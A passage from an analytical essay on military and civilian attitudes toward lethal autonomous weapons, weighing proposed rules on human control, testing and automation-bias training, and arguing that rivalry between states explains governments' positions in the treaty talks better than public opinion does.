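Human approval has the clearest support, but the December draft doesn't require it. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could allow a commander to set limits on the area, duration and types of target and then let the weapon run. Some flexibility makes sense, because a strict approval rule would outlaw the missile defences that navies already use. A rule that applied only to attacks on people would avoid that problem and might be closer to what respondents had in mind.

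Testing should be the easiest rule to agree on. Under the draft, states should test the weapons in realistic simulations and make sure operators can deactivate them in time. The American soldiers surveyed after field exercises wanted similar safeguards, but they also cared about explainability and reliability, which the expert group dropped. They might not want an international body to set the standard, though the senior officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted AI no less under international rules than under American ones.

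Opinion surveys have hardly covered training against automation bias, so the case for it rests on behavioural evidence, mainly the West Point aircraft experiment, which couldn't show that training was what protected the cadets. A rule requiring such training would be uncontroversial and might do some good. It would matter most for decision-support software, which the CCW's definition of autonomous weapons excludes because a person still chooses the target. The voluntary Political Declaration is more relevant to that software.

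Neither military personnel nor civilians would support a ban on all military AI. The CCW talks have never been about such a ban, although the phrase "killer robots" can make it sound as if campaigners want to prohibit everything from drones to satellite analysis.

### Does the gap stand in the way?

The 1997 debate over a landmine ban supports the view that disagreement between soldiers and civilians can block a treaty, since the public sympathized with the ban but President Clinton's serving commanders opposed it. Governments take military advice on what they can safely give up, and delegations to arms talks often include officers. If officers favor autonomous weapons more than voters do, their advice will tend to be more hostile to a ban. However, the surveys covered cadets, mid-career students and veterans, not the people who give that advice. An officer can also oppose a treaty because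 it is unverifiable while disliking the weapon as much as any civilian does.

The gap between military and civilian attitudes seems too small to affect the content of a treaty. The part of the Georgia Tech gap that concerned autonomy could be due to chance, and Dutch defence staff seemed at least as wary as civilians. Negotiators could write a rule on human control without strong opposition from either side. That doesn't show a treaty is likely, because a rule that few people would resist may not have many people pushing for it.

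The evidence best supports rivalry between states as the explanation for governments' positions on arms control. In the campaigners' 2018 poll, Turkey had the highest opposition to autonomous weapons of any country, at 78%, yet in 2026 its government wanted no binding instrument. The British public was the least accepting of the nine that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, but at the September meeting Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and didn't call for a treaty. Two countries don't prove a pattern, and online polls in Turkey probably miss many poorer and rural people. Still, if public opinion decided these positions, Turkey would probably not be among the opponents. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. All four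 face armed rivals or have recently been at war.

Rivalry doesn't rule out every agreement, though. The United States, Russia and China all joined the laser protocol because each could expect to lose if everyone's soldiers might be blinded. Opinion could also help by making some concessions politically easier than others. If an American president promised that a person would approve every attack on people, that would match what four in five Americans say they want and what many officers already prefer. The president would still need a reason to believe that Russia and China were doing the same.
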